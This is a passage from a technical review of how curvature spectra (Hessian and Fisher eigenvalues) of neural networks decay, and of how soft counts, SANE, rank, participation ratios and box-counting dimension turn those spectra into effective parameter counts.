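For the preconditioned Gauss–Newton matrix, this quantity fell only as about $k^{-0.1}$ to $k^{-0.2}$. With an exponent of 0.15, each tenfold range of ranks offers about seven times as much improvement as the one before. Millions of nearly flat directions can together offer more improvement than the steep ones, even though each may offer little by itself.

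But some of that may be noise, because the researchers estimate the gradient from a finite sample of $n$ tokens. If the model's probabilities are accurate, sampling error adds roughly $h_k/n$ to $g_k^2$. This raises the apparent improvement in every direction by the same amount, roughly $1/(2n)$, which would make the curve look flatter than it is. The quadratic approximation is also least reliable in the flattest directions.

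The Hessian also had large negative eigenvalues. With preconditioning and batches of 64, they were as large in magnitude as the positive ones, and with batches of 1,024 they were considerably larger. Nearly all of their eigenvectors lay in one type of layer, the first half of each MLP block. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the cause is neurons that almost never activate. Such a neuron's gradients are usually zero, so Adam's estimate of their size shrinks toward zero, and dividing by it makes the curvature enormous. If they are right, these extreme values largely result from Adam's rescaling. But the Hessian has negative eigenvalues even without preconditioning, so rescaling cannot be the only cause of the negative curvature.

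The tail appears to be a power law, but the evidence is limited. Meterez and colleagues tested their method on artificial spectra with known eigenvalues, including two power laws, and recovered them accurately, so the measurement itself is unlikely to produce the straight line seen on a log-log plot. But they fitted only a power law to the tail, and only for one architecture of one size. With an exponent of 0.96, the eigenvalues fall by a factor of about 80 from rank 100,000 to 10 million, and a gently curved line could look straight over that range.

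### Sloppy spectra

Physicists had already studied spectra without gaps in models with many parameters. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) reviews models of cell signaling, combustion, radioactive decay and many other systems. In most of these models, the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix span many orders of magnitude and are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The researchers call them sloppy because the data determine a few combinations of parameters well and constrain the others only very loosely.

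Even spacing on a logarithmic scale means that the eigenvalues shrink geometrically:

$$h_k=h_1e^{-c(k-1)},$$

where $c$ sets the rate. Such a spectrum has a density proportional to $1/h$, not the $1/h^2$ of a power law with $s=1$. It has about $\tfrac1c\ln(h_1/z)$ eigenvalues above a resolution $z$, compared with $h_1/z$ for the power law.

These formulas give very different counts. Suppose that both spectra start at 1, and that the sloppy one has 100 eigenvalues in every tenfold range of curvature:

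| Resolution $z$ | Directions above $z$, power law | Directions above $z$, sloppy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 400 |

Making the resolution ten times finer multiplies the power-law count by ten but adds only 100 to the sloppy count. A sloppy spectrum therefore has a fairly well-defined effective dimension, even though it has no gap.

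We can tell a power law from a geometric spectrum by measuring the slope at different ranks. On log-log axes, a power law has the same slope everywhere, while a geometric spectrum gets steeper in proportion to rank. A power law fitted to a short stretch of a geometric spectrum will still give an exponent, but that exponent should grow a hundredfold between ranks 100,000 and 10 million. It grew nowhere near that much in the language model of Meterez and colleagues, so the tail of its spectrum is not sloppy in the sense of being geometric.

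The classifier that Bauer and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 is a better candidate for a power law. It has about 270,000 parameters, and they trained it until it classified every training image correctly. They estimated the Fisher matrix from 1,500 images. With ten possible labels per image, this estimate has at most 15,000 nonzero eigenvalues, which they could compute directly from a 15,000-by-15,000 matrix. The eigenvalue density was about $1/h$ over many orders of magnitude. This pattern emerged during training, as moderate eigenvalues became rarer and small ones more common.

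The estimate sets the curvature in the remaining 255,000 or so directions to zero without measuring it. Using few images could also distort the smallest nonzero eigenvalues, although Bauer and colleagues report that the spectrum stabilized quickly as they added images.

Xie and colleagues report a density near $1/h^2$ for the largest eigenvalues of one CIFAR-10 classifier, while Bauer and colleagues report a density near $1/h$ for the small eigenvalues of another. A spectrum that falls as $1/k$ at first and then steepens would match both results. The language model's spectrum does not steepen in this way, but that model differs in size, architecture and data, and it had not fitted its training data exactly. Nobody has yet measured the same network over the whole range and compared the two shapes.

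Rescaling some of the parameters can also change the shape of a spectrum. Quinn and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the widths of the set of all predictions a model can make. These widths do not depend on the parameters' units, and in many models they also shrink geometrically. Preconditioning also rescales the parameters. The language model's tail kept its exponent under Adam's rescaling, which is reassuring, but other rescalings could still change it.

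### Spectra that bend

A spectrum could also bend on logarithmic axes without becoming geometric. In the short single-author preprint *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Calvo (2026) found such a bend in a related spectrum, the singular values of the gradient of the loss with respect to one layer's weights. This gradient is a matrix, and its singular values measure how strong it is along different pairs of input and output directions.

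Calvo sorted these singular values and fitted three curves to them: a power law (a straight line on log-log axes), an exponential, and a parabola on log-log axes, which Calvo calls log-normal. Calvo compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes each adjustable parameter.

The parabola fit best in 21 of 24 layers in the CIFAR networks. In ResNet-50, trained on a set of small images in 200 classes, it fit best in 39 of 54 layers both before and after training. The power law fit best in 12 layers before training and in none afterward. The result was less clear for VGG-16, where the parabola fit best in 11 of 15 layers before training but in only 6 at the end, with 5 for the exponential and 4 for the power law.

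Calvo's comparison shows that an exact power law is usually a worse description than a slightly curved one, but not that the curvature is large enough to matter for a count. A straight line is a special case of a parabola, so the parabola always fits at least as well. With the 20 singular values that Calvo used for each CIFAR layer, the criterion penalizes the parabola's extra coefficient by only about 3. Sorted values form a smooth curve with very little scatter, so even a slight bend can improve the fit by more than that penalty. The criterion also assumes independent errors, which sorted values don't have.

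Singular values of the gradient also differ from the eigenvalues of the Hessian. Calvo measured the loss curvature along each of the gradient's singular directions, and in convolutional layers it was roughly proportional to the square of the singular value. If that relation holds, a bend in one spectrum appears in the other. But the gradient's singular directions need not be eigenvectors of the Hessian, and the test covers at most 100 directions per layer. Nobody has made the same comparison for the long tail of a whole network's Hessian, where effective dimensions differ most.

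### Why would curvature decay gradually?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for different parts of the pattern in these spectra, but none predicts from first principles that a deep network's exponent should be close to 1.

Xie and colleagues appeal to maximum entropy, the principle that a system should be as disordered as its constraints allow. They look for the density $p(h)$ that maximizes its own entropy plus a term for the volume of parameter space around the minimum, which is larger when the eigenvalues are small. With the signs written so that small eigenvalues increase the volume, the quantity to maximize is

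$$-\int p(h)\ln p(h)\,dh\;-\;b\int p(h)\ln h\,dh,$$

and the solution is $p(h)\propto h^{-b}$, a power law. The weight $b$ is the density exponent, so $b=2$ corresponds to $s=1$. But nothing in the argument sets $b$. It has to come from the measured spectrum.

The power law also follows from the choice of constraint. If we fixed the average of $h$ instead of the average of $\ln h$, the same principle would give an exponential density. If we fixed both the average and the variance of $\ln h$, it would give a log-normal density. Xie and colleagues also found exponents near 1 in the vibrations of 9,166 proteins, but their argument does not explain why networks and proteins should have the same value of $b$.

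Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, also start from a kind of entropy, but they model the matrices of features that a network learns. In their model, the more structure an architecture imposes on the eigenvectors, the more slowly the density of eigenvalues falls off. The tail's exponent depends on a parameter $\kappa$, which measures how much freedom the eigenvectors have. When they fitted the model to the weights of a small image classifier, smaller batches gave smaller values of $\kappa$ and heavier tails. Unlike Xie and colleagues' argument, this ties the exponent to a property of the network. However, $\kappa$ is still fitted, and they measured the spectra of weight matrices, not of the Hessian.

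Another possible source is the data. In linear regression with squared error (and the usual factor of ½), the Hessian is

$$H=\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top,$$

the correlation matrix of the inputs. Its eigenvalues say how much the inputs vary in each direction, and the labels do not appear at all. If the inputs vary a lot in a few directions and less and less in the others, the curvature must decay in the same way.

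*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the input correlations of images, text and sounds all have eigenvalues spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Mao and colleagues argue that sloppiness in deep networks needs a different explanation from sloppiness in ordinary models. In many sloppy models, the predictions are smooth functions of a variable such as time, and smoothness alone limits what the model can do. For example, if a prediction is a sum of terms $a_kt^k$ with $t$ no larger than ½ and every coefficient between −1 and 1, the tenth-power term can change it by at most about 0.001, and this bound halves with each further term. A large network has no such limit, since it can fit even random labels, so they look for the cause of sloppiness in the task.

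Their mathematics covers linear models and describes the paths training takes through the space of predictions, not the Hessian of a deep network. The experiment by Kühn and Rosenow is more direct evidence, since changing the variation in the images changed how sharply their network's spectrum divided. The labels also matter. When Bauer and colleagues shuffled the labels of the same images, which leaves the input correlations unchanged, large and moderate eigenvalues became more common during training instead of rarer.

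The theory of very wide networks accounts for the outliers. In *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) study networks with random weights in the limit of infinite width. They use mean-field theory, a method from physics, to replace the individual neurons with a few averages, such as how similar a layer's activity is for two different inputs. They find that a few Fisher eigenvalues are far larger than all the others.

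A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that a network has one output and $n$ training examples, that each example's gradient has length 1, and that any two gradients have a dot product of $q$. The nonzero eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix for squared error are then

$$q+\frac{1-q}{n}\quad\text{(once)},\qquad \frac{1-q}{n}\quad\text{($n-1$ times)}.$$

With $q=0.5$ and 1,000 examples, one eigenvalue is about 0.5 and the other 999 are 0.0005. The large one comes from the component that all the gradients share. Gradients have a shared component whenever the network has bias terms or an activation function whose average output is not zero, such as ReLU. A network with several outputs has one such large eigenvalue per output. In regression, these large eigenvalues become equal in the limit of infinite width, but in a classifier the softmax makes them differ, giving one outlier per class.

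This explains why even an untrained classifier can have outliers, but not why a spectrum would have a power-law tail. In the small calculation, the eigenvalues other than the outliers are all equal. The theory also assumes random weights and random inputs, and Xie and colleagues found that networks with random weights fail their power-law test. The gradual decay in their trained networks must therefore depend on training.

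Arjevani offers an explanation based on symmetry that applies to trained networks of finite size. When a problem treats several things identically, its Hessian has repeated eigenvalues. For instance, a matrix for three interchangeable classes might be

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1&1\\1&3&1\\1&1&3\end{pmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalues 5, 2 and 2. If we make the first class slightly different by changing its diagonal entry to 3.3, the eigenvalues become about 5.11, 2.19 and 2. The repeated eigenvalue has split into two that are close together.

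Arjevani argues that a trained network often lies near a more symmetric version of itself, which has a slightly different architecture, data distribution or way of measuring distances between parameters. In the symmetric version, huge numbers of eigenvalues are equal, many of them exactly zero. In the real network, these eigenvalues split into clusters. For data made of $k$ Gaussian clusters, one eigenvalue that occurs $k-1$ times splits into $k-1$ separate outliers, so 15 classes give 14 outliers, close to the rule of one per class.

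The argument also applies to problems without classes. In a regression problem with $d$ inputs, the number of outliers grew in proportion to $d$. The argument also covers very small networks, where theories based on large random matrices do not apply. For these networks, it predicts how many eigenvalues belong to each cluster, but it does not give a decay exponent, and distinct clusters are different from the smooth tail that Meterez and colleagues measured. Arjevani analyzes three-layer ReLU networks in detail but only briefly sketches the analysis for convolutional networks and transformers.

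## How many parameters does a soft count find in a power-law spectrum?

The soft count scores each direction between 0 and 1 for how strongly the data determine it, then adds up the scores. It comes from MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), where he credits the framework to Stephen Gull and John Skilling.

### Deriving the count

Let $t_k$ be the position along the $k$-th eigenvector of the Hessian, and suppose its prior is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1/a$. Here $a$ is the prior's precision, so a larger $a$ means a narrower prior.

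If the error $\ell$ is minus a log-probability, as cross-entropy is, then the probability of $n$ training examples is proportional to $e^{-nL}$. Near a minimum at $\hat t_k$, the loss is quadratic with curvature $h_k$. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the data gives

$$\exp\Big[-\tfrac12\,a\,t_k^2-\tfrac12\,n h_k\,(t_k-\hat t_k)^2\Big].$$

This is another Gaussian in $t_k$, with precision $nh_k+a$. The data contribute $nh_k$ and the prior contributes $a$, so the data's share of the precision is $nh_k/(nh_k+a)$. The new mean lies that same fraction of the way from zero to the best-fitting value $\hat t_k$.

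Dividing the top and bottom by $n$ and adding up the directions gives the soft count:

$$N(z)=\sum_k\frac{h_k}{h_k+z},\qquad z=\frac{a}{n}.$$

With a prior precision of $a=1$ and $n=10{,}000$ examples, $z$ is 0.0001. A direction with curvature 0.01 counts as 0.99 of a parameter, one with curvature 0.0001 as half a parameter, and one with curvature 0.000001 as about 0.01 of a parameter. For squared error, $z$ also depends on the noise variance $\sigma^2$, with $z=a\sigma^2/n$.

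MacKay used the count to estimate the noise variance. Each well-determined parameter fits about one data point's worth of noise. With 100 data points and a count of 10, the squared residuals should add up to about 100 − 10 = 90 times the noise variance.

The derivation is exact for a linear model with Gaussian noise. For a neural network, it relies on the quadratic approximation around the trained parameters.

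### A gap has to be deep

If a network has a million parameters, with 50 eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to $10^{-10}$, its soft count is 49.5 at $z=0.01$ and 51 at $z=0.0001$. Making the resolution a hundred times finer hardly changes the count, so without worrying much about $z$, we can say this network uses about 50 parameters.

The soft count requires a larger gap between the large and small eigenvalues than a sharp cutoff does. If the small eigenvalues are $10^{-6}$ instead, a cutoff at $z = 0.01$ still gives 50. But each small eigenvalue now adds 0.0001 to the soft count, so a million of them add 100, twice as much as the large ones. The soft count is stable only if the small eigenvalues sum to much less than $z$ times the number of large ones.

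### The scaling law

For a power-law spectrum, $h_k=h_1k^{-s}$. Write $K=h_1/z$ for the ratio of the largest curvature to the resolution. Each term of the soft count becomes $1/(1+k^s/K)$. When the count is large, an integral approximates the sum well. For $s$ above 1, substituting $k=K^{1/s}t$ gives

$$N\approx K^{1/s}\int_0^\infty\frac{dt}{1+t^s}=K^{1/s}\,\frac{\pi/s}{\sin(\pi/s)}.$$

The factor $K^{1/s}$ is the number of directions with curvature above $z$. The second factor accounts for the partial scores and is 1.57 when $s=2$.

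At $s=1$ the integral to infinity diverges, so we have to stop at the number of parameters, $p$:

$$N\approx\int_0^p\frac{dk}{1+k/K}=K\ln\!\Big(1+\frac pK\Big).$$

For a network with 150 million parameters, the counts are:

| Decay exponent $s$ | Count at $K=10^4$ | Count at $K=10^6$ | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 157 | 1,570 | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 1,120 | 24,000 | 21 times |
| 1 | 96,000 | 5.0 million | 52 times |
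| 0.96 | 163,000 | 8.5 million | 52 times |
| 0.65 | 15 million | 134 million | 9 times |

Meterez and colleagues fitted the last two exponents to the tails of their language model's Gauss–Newton and Hessian spectra. The table extends these power laws up to the largest eigenvalue. The real spectra do not follow them that far, so these rows only illustrate how sensitive the count is.

The exponent is a property of the spectrum, but the count also depends on the resolution $z$. At $s=1$, the count for the same network is 96,000 or 5 million parameters depending on $z$, and the spectrum gives no reason to prefer either value.

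### When small curvatures make up most of the count

Wilson's description of the soft count as the number of relatively large eigenvalues fits a spectrum with a deep gap, but not a power law with $s=1$. At $K=10^4$, only 10,000 directions have curvature above $z$. The other 150 million or so each add less than a half to the count, but together they make up 93% of it, compared with half when $s=2$.

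At $s=1$ or below, the soft count therefore depends on the parameter count it was meant to replace, even if the extra directions are nearly flat. Suppose we double $p$ to 300 million and continue the same power law, keeping $K=10^4$. The soft count stays at 157 for $s=2$, rises from 96,000 to 103,000 for $s=1$, and rises from 15 million to about 20 million for $s=0.65$.

Leaving out the small eigenvalues can also greatly lower the count. In their study of how test error varies with network width, Maddox and colleagues ran 100 Lanczos steps and used only about 100 leading eigenvalues, reasoning that the rest would contribute negligibly. In the example with $s=1$ and $K=10^4$, the first 100 eigenvalues contribute only 99.5 to a count of 96,000. Nobody has established that their networks have such a tail, and a truncated count may still rank networks correctly. Maddox and colleagues saw a similar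 trend in networks with up to 6,000 parameters, for which they computed every eigenvalue. This supports the trend in the larger networks but doesn't show that the counts there are the right size.

It is possible to include the tail without finding each eigenvalue. A direction with curvature far below $z$ contributes about $h_k/z$, so only the total of these small curvatures matters. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature gives the weight $w_i$ of each Ritz value $x_i$, and the count is then approximately

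$$N(z)\approx p\sum_i w_i\,\frac{x_i}{x_i+z}.$$

When there are no negative eigenvalues, $m$ steps are enough for resolutions down to roughly $h_1/m^2$. A soft count over the Ritz values without their weights can never exceed $m$.

Such flat directions can add up to a large soft count even when each one is nearly irrelevant. Maddox and colleagues moved a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 62,000 parameters along random directions that avoided the top 200 eigenvectors, and the classifier still gave more than 99% of images the same label. This doesn't show that a soft count should exclude flat directions. A random step spreads its length over tens of thousands of directions, so the experiment tests the average curvature of the tail, while the soft count depends on the total.

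### Negative eigenvalues

The derivation assumes a minimum, where no curvature is negative. Hessians computed in practice have negative eigenvalues, and the formula gives nonsensical scores for them. At $z=0.01$, an eigenvalue of −0.009 contributes −9, one of −0.011 contributes +11, and one of −1 contributes slightly more than 1. If $nh_k+a$ is negative, the score is meaningless because no Gaussian posterior exists along direction $k$.

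The earlier example of a network that computes $ab$ shows how the possible repairs differ. Its output depends on one quantity, the product, but its Hessian had eigenvalues 2.5 and −0.5, and its Gauss–Newton matrix 2 and 0. With $z=0.01$ the counts are:

| Method | Count |
|---|---|
| Hessian, formula applied as it stands | 2.02 |
| Hessian, absolute values | 1.98 |
| Hessian, negative eigenvalues set to zero | 1.00 |
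| Gauss–Newton matrix | 1.00 |

Taking absolute values counts the idle direction as a full parameter. Setting negative eigenvalues to zero works here, but it may inflate the count in a large network. If the residual term $R$ makes the eigenvalues of many flat directions slightly positive and those of as many others slightly negative, the positive errors add to the count, and the negative ones no longer offset them.

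The Gauss–Newton matrix is usually the better choice because its count has a clear meaning as MacKay's count for the network treated as linear in its parameters. However, it omits the curvature in $R$.

### Choosing the resolution

The derivation suggests using $z=a/n$, with a prior chosen in advance. More data then make the resolution finer and raise the count, which is sensible because more data determine more directions. Maddox and colleagues observed this increase in a linear regression with 200 features and in a small Bayesian neural network. If the spectrum stays the same, ten times as much data makes $K$ ten times larger. In the example with 150 million parameters, increasing $K$ from $10^4$ to $10^5$ multiplies the count by about 7.6 at $s=1$, from 96,000 to 731,000, and by about three at $s=2$.

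The prior also keeps the count from depending on the units of the weights. If we express a weight in units ten times smaller, its value becomes ten times larger and its curvature falls by a factor of 100. If we keep the same $z$ in the new units, the weight's score falls too, although the network hasn't changed. But the prior's precision also falls by a factor of 100, so the ratio of $nh_k$ to $a$ stays the same. MacKay first chooses coordinates in which the prior is equally wide in every direction, and then computes the eigenvalues.

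For deep networks, the prior often comes from weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small during training. If the penalty adds $\tfrac12 c\sum_k t_k^2$ to the average loss, the prior precision is $a=nc$, so the resolution is $z=c$.

The factor of $n$ is easy to omit. Maddox and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0001 and described it as roughly a Gaussian prior with variance 1,000. If the loss is averaged over 50,000 images, as is standard, this weight decay corresponds to a prior precision of 5, or a variance of 0.2. A variance of 1,000 would lower $z$ from $10^{-4}$ to $2\times10^{-8}$. For the 150-million-parameter example with $s=1$ and $h_1=1$, that would raise the count from 96,000 to 69 million.

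MacKay's own approach was to estimate $a$ from the data. The evidence for $a$ is the probability of the data after averaging over all parameter values that the prior allows. If $a$ is too small, the prior spreads its probability over many parameter values that fit badly. If $a$ is too large, it rules out values that fit well. Setting the derivative of the log evidence to zero gives

$$\frac1a=\frac{\sum_k t_k^2}{N(a/n)}.$$

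The left side is the variance that the prior assumes. The right side estimates it from the fitted parameters, dividing by the number of parameters that the data determine, not by the total number. We can start with a guess for $a$, compute the count, update $a$, and repeat.

MacKay used this method in *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*, which describes his winning entry in a 1993 contest to predict a building's energy use. He set 28 precisions at once, one for each group of weights, and said the calculation took little computation for networks with a few hundred parameters. In *SANE*, Wang and Roberts (2023) considered the calculation infeasible for tracking a network during training.

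The evidence may not determine $a$ very precisely even when it works. In a curve-fitting example with 60 basis functions, MacKay found a best value of 2.5, with a one-standard-deviation range from 1.3 to 5.0. Across a similar range, the count for the network with $s=1$ could more than triple, from 96,000 to about 318,000. With $s=2$, the count would only double.

*On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks* criticizes using a single best value of $a$, since one can average over all values exactly. The result doesn't contain $a$, so it gives no particular $z$ for a soft count. MacKay's reply to this kind of concern is that a single value is a good approximation when the evidence has a strong peak and the predictions change little near it.

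The simplest option is to use the same constant $z$ for every network, but how the networks rank can then depend on the constant. Suppose two networks each have 150 million parameters. Network A has $h_1=1$ and $s=1$, while network B has $h_1=10{,}000$ and $s=2$. At $z=0.1$, B has the larger count, about 497 compared with about 165 for A. At $z=0.001$, A has the larger count, about 11,900 compared with about 4,970 for B.

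It is therefore safer to report the count over a range of resolutions. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) does this for a related Fisher matrix, which measures how a language model's predictions respond to changes in its activations, not its parameters. The eigenvalue at rank $k$ fell roughly as $1/k$ between ranks 2 and 80. Picozzi fitted curves to the soft count at four resolutions and tested them at others. A curve with an upper limit had a median error about 16 times smaller than a pure power law with the same number of fitted constants. We should expect an upper limit because a finite matrix's soft count can never exceed its number of nonzero eigenvalues, so a slope measured at one resolution can mislead us about the count at a much finer one.

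### Measuring curvature relative to the sharpest directions

Wang and Roberts instead let the resolution change with the network. Their measure, the Sharpness Adjusted Number of Effective parameters, or SANE, replaces $z$ with a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the second-largest eigenvalue:

$$\text{SANE}=\sum_k\frac{h_k}{h_k+\alpha h_2}.$$

Wang and Roberts wanted a measure that would work at large learning rates. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ diverges if any eigenvalue exceeds $2/\eta$. In a real network, the largest eigenvalue often rises to about this limit, the loss spikes, and training then recovers. They chose $h_2$ because preliminary evidence suggested that this rise mostly affects $h_1$.

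During these spikes, the ordinary soft count came close to 100, the number of Lanczos steps used. The networks had nearly 30,000 parameters, so this ceiling came from the measurement method. SANE also peaked during the spikes, but it did not hit the ceiling and was fairly stable between spikes.

Multiplying every eigenvalue by the same number leaves SANE unchanged. For an exact power law, $h_2 = h_1 2^{-s}$, so $K$ becomes $2^s/\alpha$ and SANE depends only on $s$, $p$ and $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.001$ and 150 million parameters, SANE is about 22,000 for $s=1$ and 99 for $s=2$, however sharp the network is.

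Setting $z=\alpha h_2$ changes the meaning of the count. In MacKay's terms, it is like using a prior that narrows whenever the loss gets sharper. SANE also depends heavily on the single eigenvalue $h_2$. If $h_2$ doubles while the tail stays the same, each tail direction's score falls by about half. SANE still requires a choice of $\alpha$. Wang and Roberts say they cannot yet interpret its absolute values, so they report only correlations.

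They trained 225 networks on 1,000 clothing images, using 45 learning rates. At the end of training, the correlation with validation loss (the loss on images held out from training) was 0.42 for SANE and −0.15 for the ordinary count. A positive correlation means that networks with fewer effective parameters tended to have lower loss. For 32 networks trained on CIFAR-10, they computed the Hessian of only the last one, two or three layers. The correlations were between 0.76 and 0.88 for SANE, and between −0.75 and −0.88 for the ordinary count.

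So for the same CIFAR-10 networks, better performance tends to go with more effective parameters when the resolution is fixed, but with fewer when it is relative. This is probably because the networks differed mainly in their learning rates. Smaller learning rates allow larger eigenvalues, which raise the ordinary count even if the shape of the spectrum stays the same. SANE removes that effect, but tests on 32 networks with one architecture don't establish whether it would also help when networks differ in width, depth or data. SANE also didn't reveal overfitting in the clothing experiments, where it stayed steady between spikes while the validation loss rose.

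## What do the other definitions count, and why do they disagree?

The soft count is one of several published ways to compute a parameter count from a curvature matrix. On a power-law spectrum with 150 million eigenvalues and $s=1$, these methods give counts as low as 19 and as high as 150 million. Most of the spread comes from how each formula treats the long tail of small eigenvalues.

### Rank

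The rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero eigenvalues. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, worked out the rank for linear networks, which have no activation functions. Let $q$ be the smallest of the number of inputs, the number of outputs and the hidden widths. The Gauss–Newton matrix then has rank

$$q\,(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}}-q),$$

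provided that the inputs vary in all $d_{\text{in}}$ directions. The earlier network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs has $q=3$, so its rank is 3 × 20 = 60, the same count as before.

The full Hessian has a higher rank before training. Its number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of parameters in a smaller network, formed by subtracting $q$ from the width of every layer. Here the widths become 17, 17 and 0, which leaves 289 parameters, so the Hessian's rank is 460 − 289 = 171. This formula matched the experiments, although Singh and colleagues proved a slightly looser bound of 180. As the network fits its data, the residual term $R$ disappears and the rank falls to 60. Before then, the rank is nearly three times the number of parameters needed to specify the network's function.

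Activation functions replace many of the exact zeros with tiny eigenvalues, and counting these makes the rank jump. Singh and colleagues therefore ignored eigenvalues below a small threshold, which amounts to choosing a resolution. They found that the linear formulas still predicted the size of the bulk near zero in small ReLU and tanh networks.

Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025), in *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, show how much the activation function matters. They gave one network, the student, the task of reproducing the outputs of another, the teacher, with the same architecture. They then computed the Hessian with the student's weights equal to the teacher's, where the fit is exact. Consider a network with 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and one output, which has 110 parameters:

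- With no activation function, the rank is 10, because the network computes a weighted sum of 10 inputs.
- With the activation $x+\epsilon x^2$, the rank is 65. A quadratic function of 10 inputs without a constant term has 10 linear coefficients and 55 quadratic ones.
- With the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve, the rank is 110.

In the first two cases, the rank equals the number of coefficients needed to write down the function. In the third, Couto and colleagues conclude that no further compression is possible, but this is true only if the copy must be exact. In their experiments, only one eigenvalue per hidden unit stood apart from a bulk near zero, and the bulk moved closer to zero as the networks grew.

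Rank can also change a lot when the function barely changes. A network with 10 inputs and 1,000 hidden units has 11,000 parameters. Its rank is at most 3,002 if the activation is a fifth-degree polynomial, but 11,000 if the activation is the error function which that polynomial approximates. Every eigenvalue in a power-law spectrum is positive, so the rank is 150 million for any $s$.

### Measures of concentration

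A second group of measures depends on how unevenly the curvature is spread. The participation ratio is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_k h_k\big)^2}{\sum_k h_k^2}.$$

If $m$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it equals $m$. So does a simpler related measure, the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) divided by the largest eigenvalue. Neither needs a resolution, because multiplying all the eigenvalues by the same number doesn't change either measure.

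On the spectrum with 150 million eigenvalues and $s=1$, the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) is 19.4 times the largest eigenvalue. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is 1.64 times the largest squared, so the participation ratio is 19.4² / 1.64, or about 229. For $s=2$, the trace is 1.6 times the largest eigenvalue and the participation ratio is 2.5.

These two measures belong to one family. Divide each eigenvalue by the trace to get its share $\rho_k$ of the total curvature. The shares add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities and compute their Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The exponential of the entropy is a count:

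$$N_\alpha=\Big(\sum_k \rho_k^{\,\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The order $\alpha$ controls how much the small shares matter. Order 0 gives the rank, order 1 (taken as a limit) gives the exponential of the Shannon entropy, order 2 gives the participation ratio, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity we get the trace divided by the top eigenvalue. For $s=1$, the orders 0, ½, 1, 2 and infinity give 150 million, 31 million, 179,000, 229 and 19. So we no longer have to choose a resolution, but the choice of $\alpha$ has just as large an effect.

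Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, apply this entropy to the Hessian of a single layer. They argue that an even spectrum helps generalization because no direction is then especially sensitive to a small perturbation. They therefore expect networks with more effective directions to generalize better, whereas the usual hope is that networks with fewer do. They also take absolute values of any negative eigenvalues, arguing that these are usually very small, but the language model of Meterez and colleagues had large ones.

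Another weakness of high orders is that they depend heavily on the top few eigenvalues. If we double only the largest of the 150 million eigenvalues in the $s=1$ spectrum, the participation ratio drops from 229 to 90, and the trace divided by the top eigenvalue drops from 19 to 10. A soft count at a fixed fine resolution hardly changes. Since the largest eigenvalue of a real network can rise and fall sharply during training, a jump in the participation ratio may reflect a change in curvature along only one direction.

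### Counting boxes

Box-counting dimension comes from fractal geometry. It measures how quickly the number of boxes needed to cover a shape grows as the boxes shrink. With boxes of side 0.001, a line of length 1 takes 1,000 boxes and a unit square takes a million. Dividing the logarithm of the number of boxes by the logarithm of 1,000 gives a dimension of 1 for the line and 2 for the square. A rectangle measuring 1 by 0.1 takes 100,000 boxes, which gives 5/3, so at this scale the short side counts as two thirds of a dimension.

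Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension*, use the same idea on the space of a model's parameters, with the Fisher matrix measuring distance. A direction is long if moving along it changes the predictions a lot. The number of examples $n$ sets the box size, because $n$ examples typically determine a parameter to an accuracy of about $1/\sqrt n$. If the Fisher matrix is the same everywhere, the definition becomes

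$$d_{\text{box}}=\frac{\sum_k\ln(1+\kappa f_k)}{\ln\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{n}{2\pi}.$$

The $f_k$ are the Fisher eigenvalues, rescaled to add up to the number of parameters. When the matrix varies, we average the number of boxes over the parameter space before taking the logarithm.

The box-counting formula gives less partial credit than the soft count does. For example, when $\kappa=10^6$, a direction with eigenvalue 0.001, a thousand times the resolution $1/\kappa$, counts as 0.999 in the soft count but 0.5 in box-counting. With the same $\kappa$, a top eigenvalue of 1 and $s=2$, the box-counting total for the whole spectrum is about 227, compared with a soft count of 1,570.

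The published rescaling gives a very different answer. When $s=2$, making the eigenvalues add up to 150 million raises the largest to about 91 million. With a million examples, the box-counting dimension is about 990,000. The rescaling also makes the dimension depend on parameters that do nothing. If we add 150 million of them, the eigenvalues have to add up to 300 million, so the nonzero eigenvalues double and the dimension rises to about 1.4 million.

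Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2020), in *The power of quantum neural networks*, changed $\kappa$ to $\gamma n/(2\pi\ln n)$, where $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1, to prove a bound on the generalization gap. In *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021), they replaced the average over all parameter settings with an average over a small ball around the trained network, so the result depends on training. These changes also affect the count. In the example with $s=2$ and a million examples, the new $\kappa$ gives 344,000 with $\gamma=1$ and 50,000 with $\gamma=0.003$, the value they used to calculate the bound.

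The bound works by covering the ball with boxes. For any single network, the training loss is unlikely to be far from the loss on new data. Networks in the same box behave almost identically, so it is enough to check one per box and add up the chances of failure. For a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the probability that some network inside it has a generalization gap above $4M\varepsilon/\sqrt\kappa$ is at most

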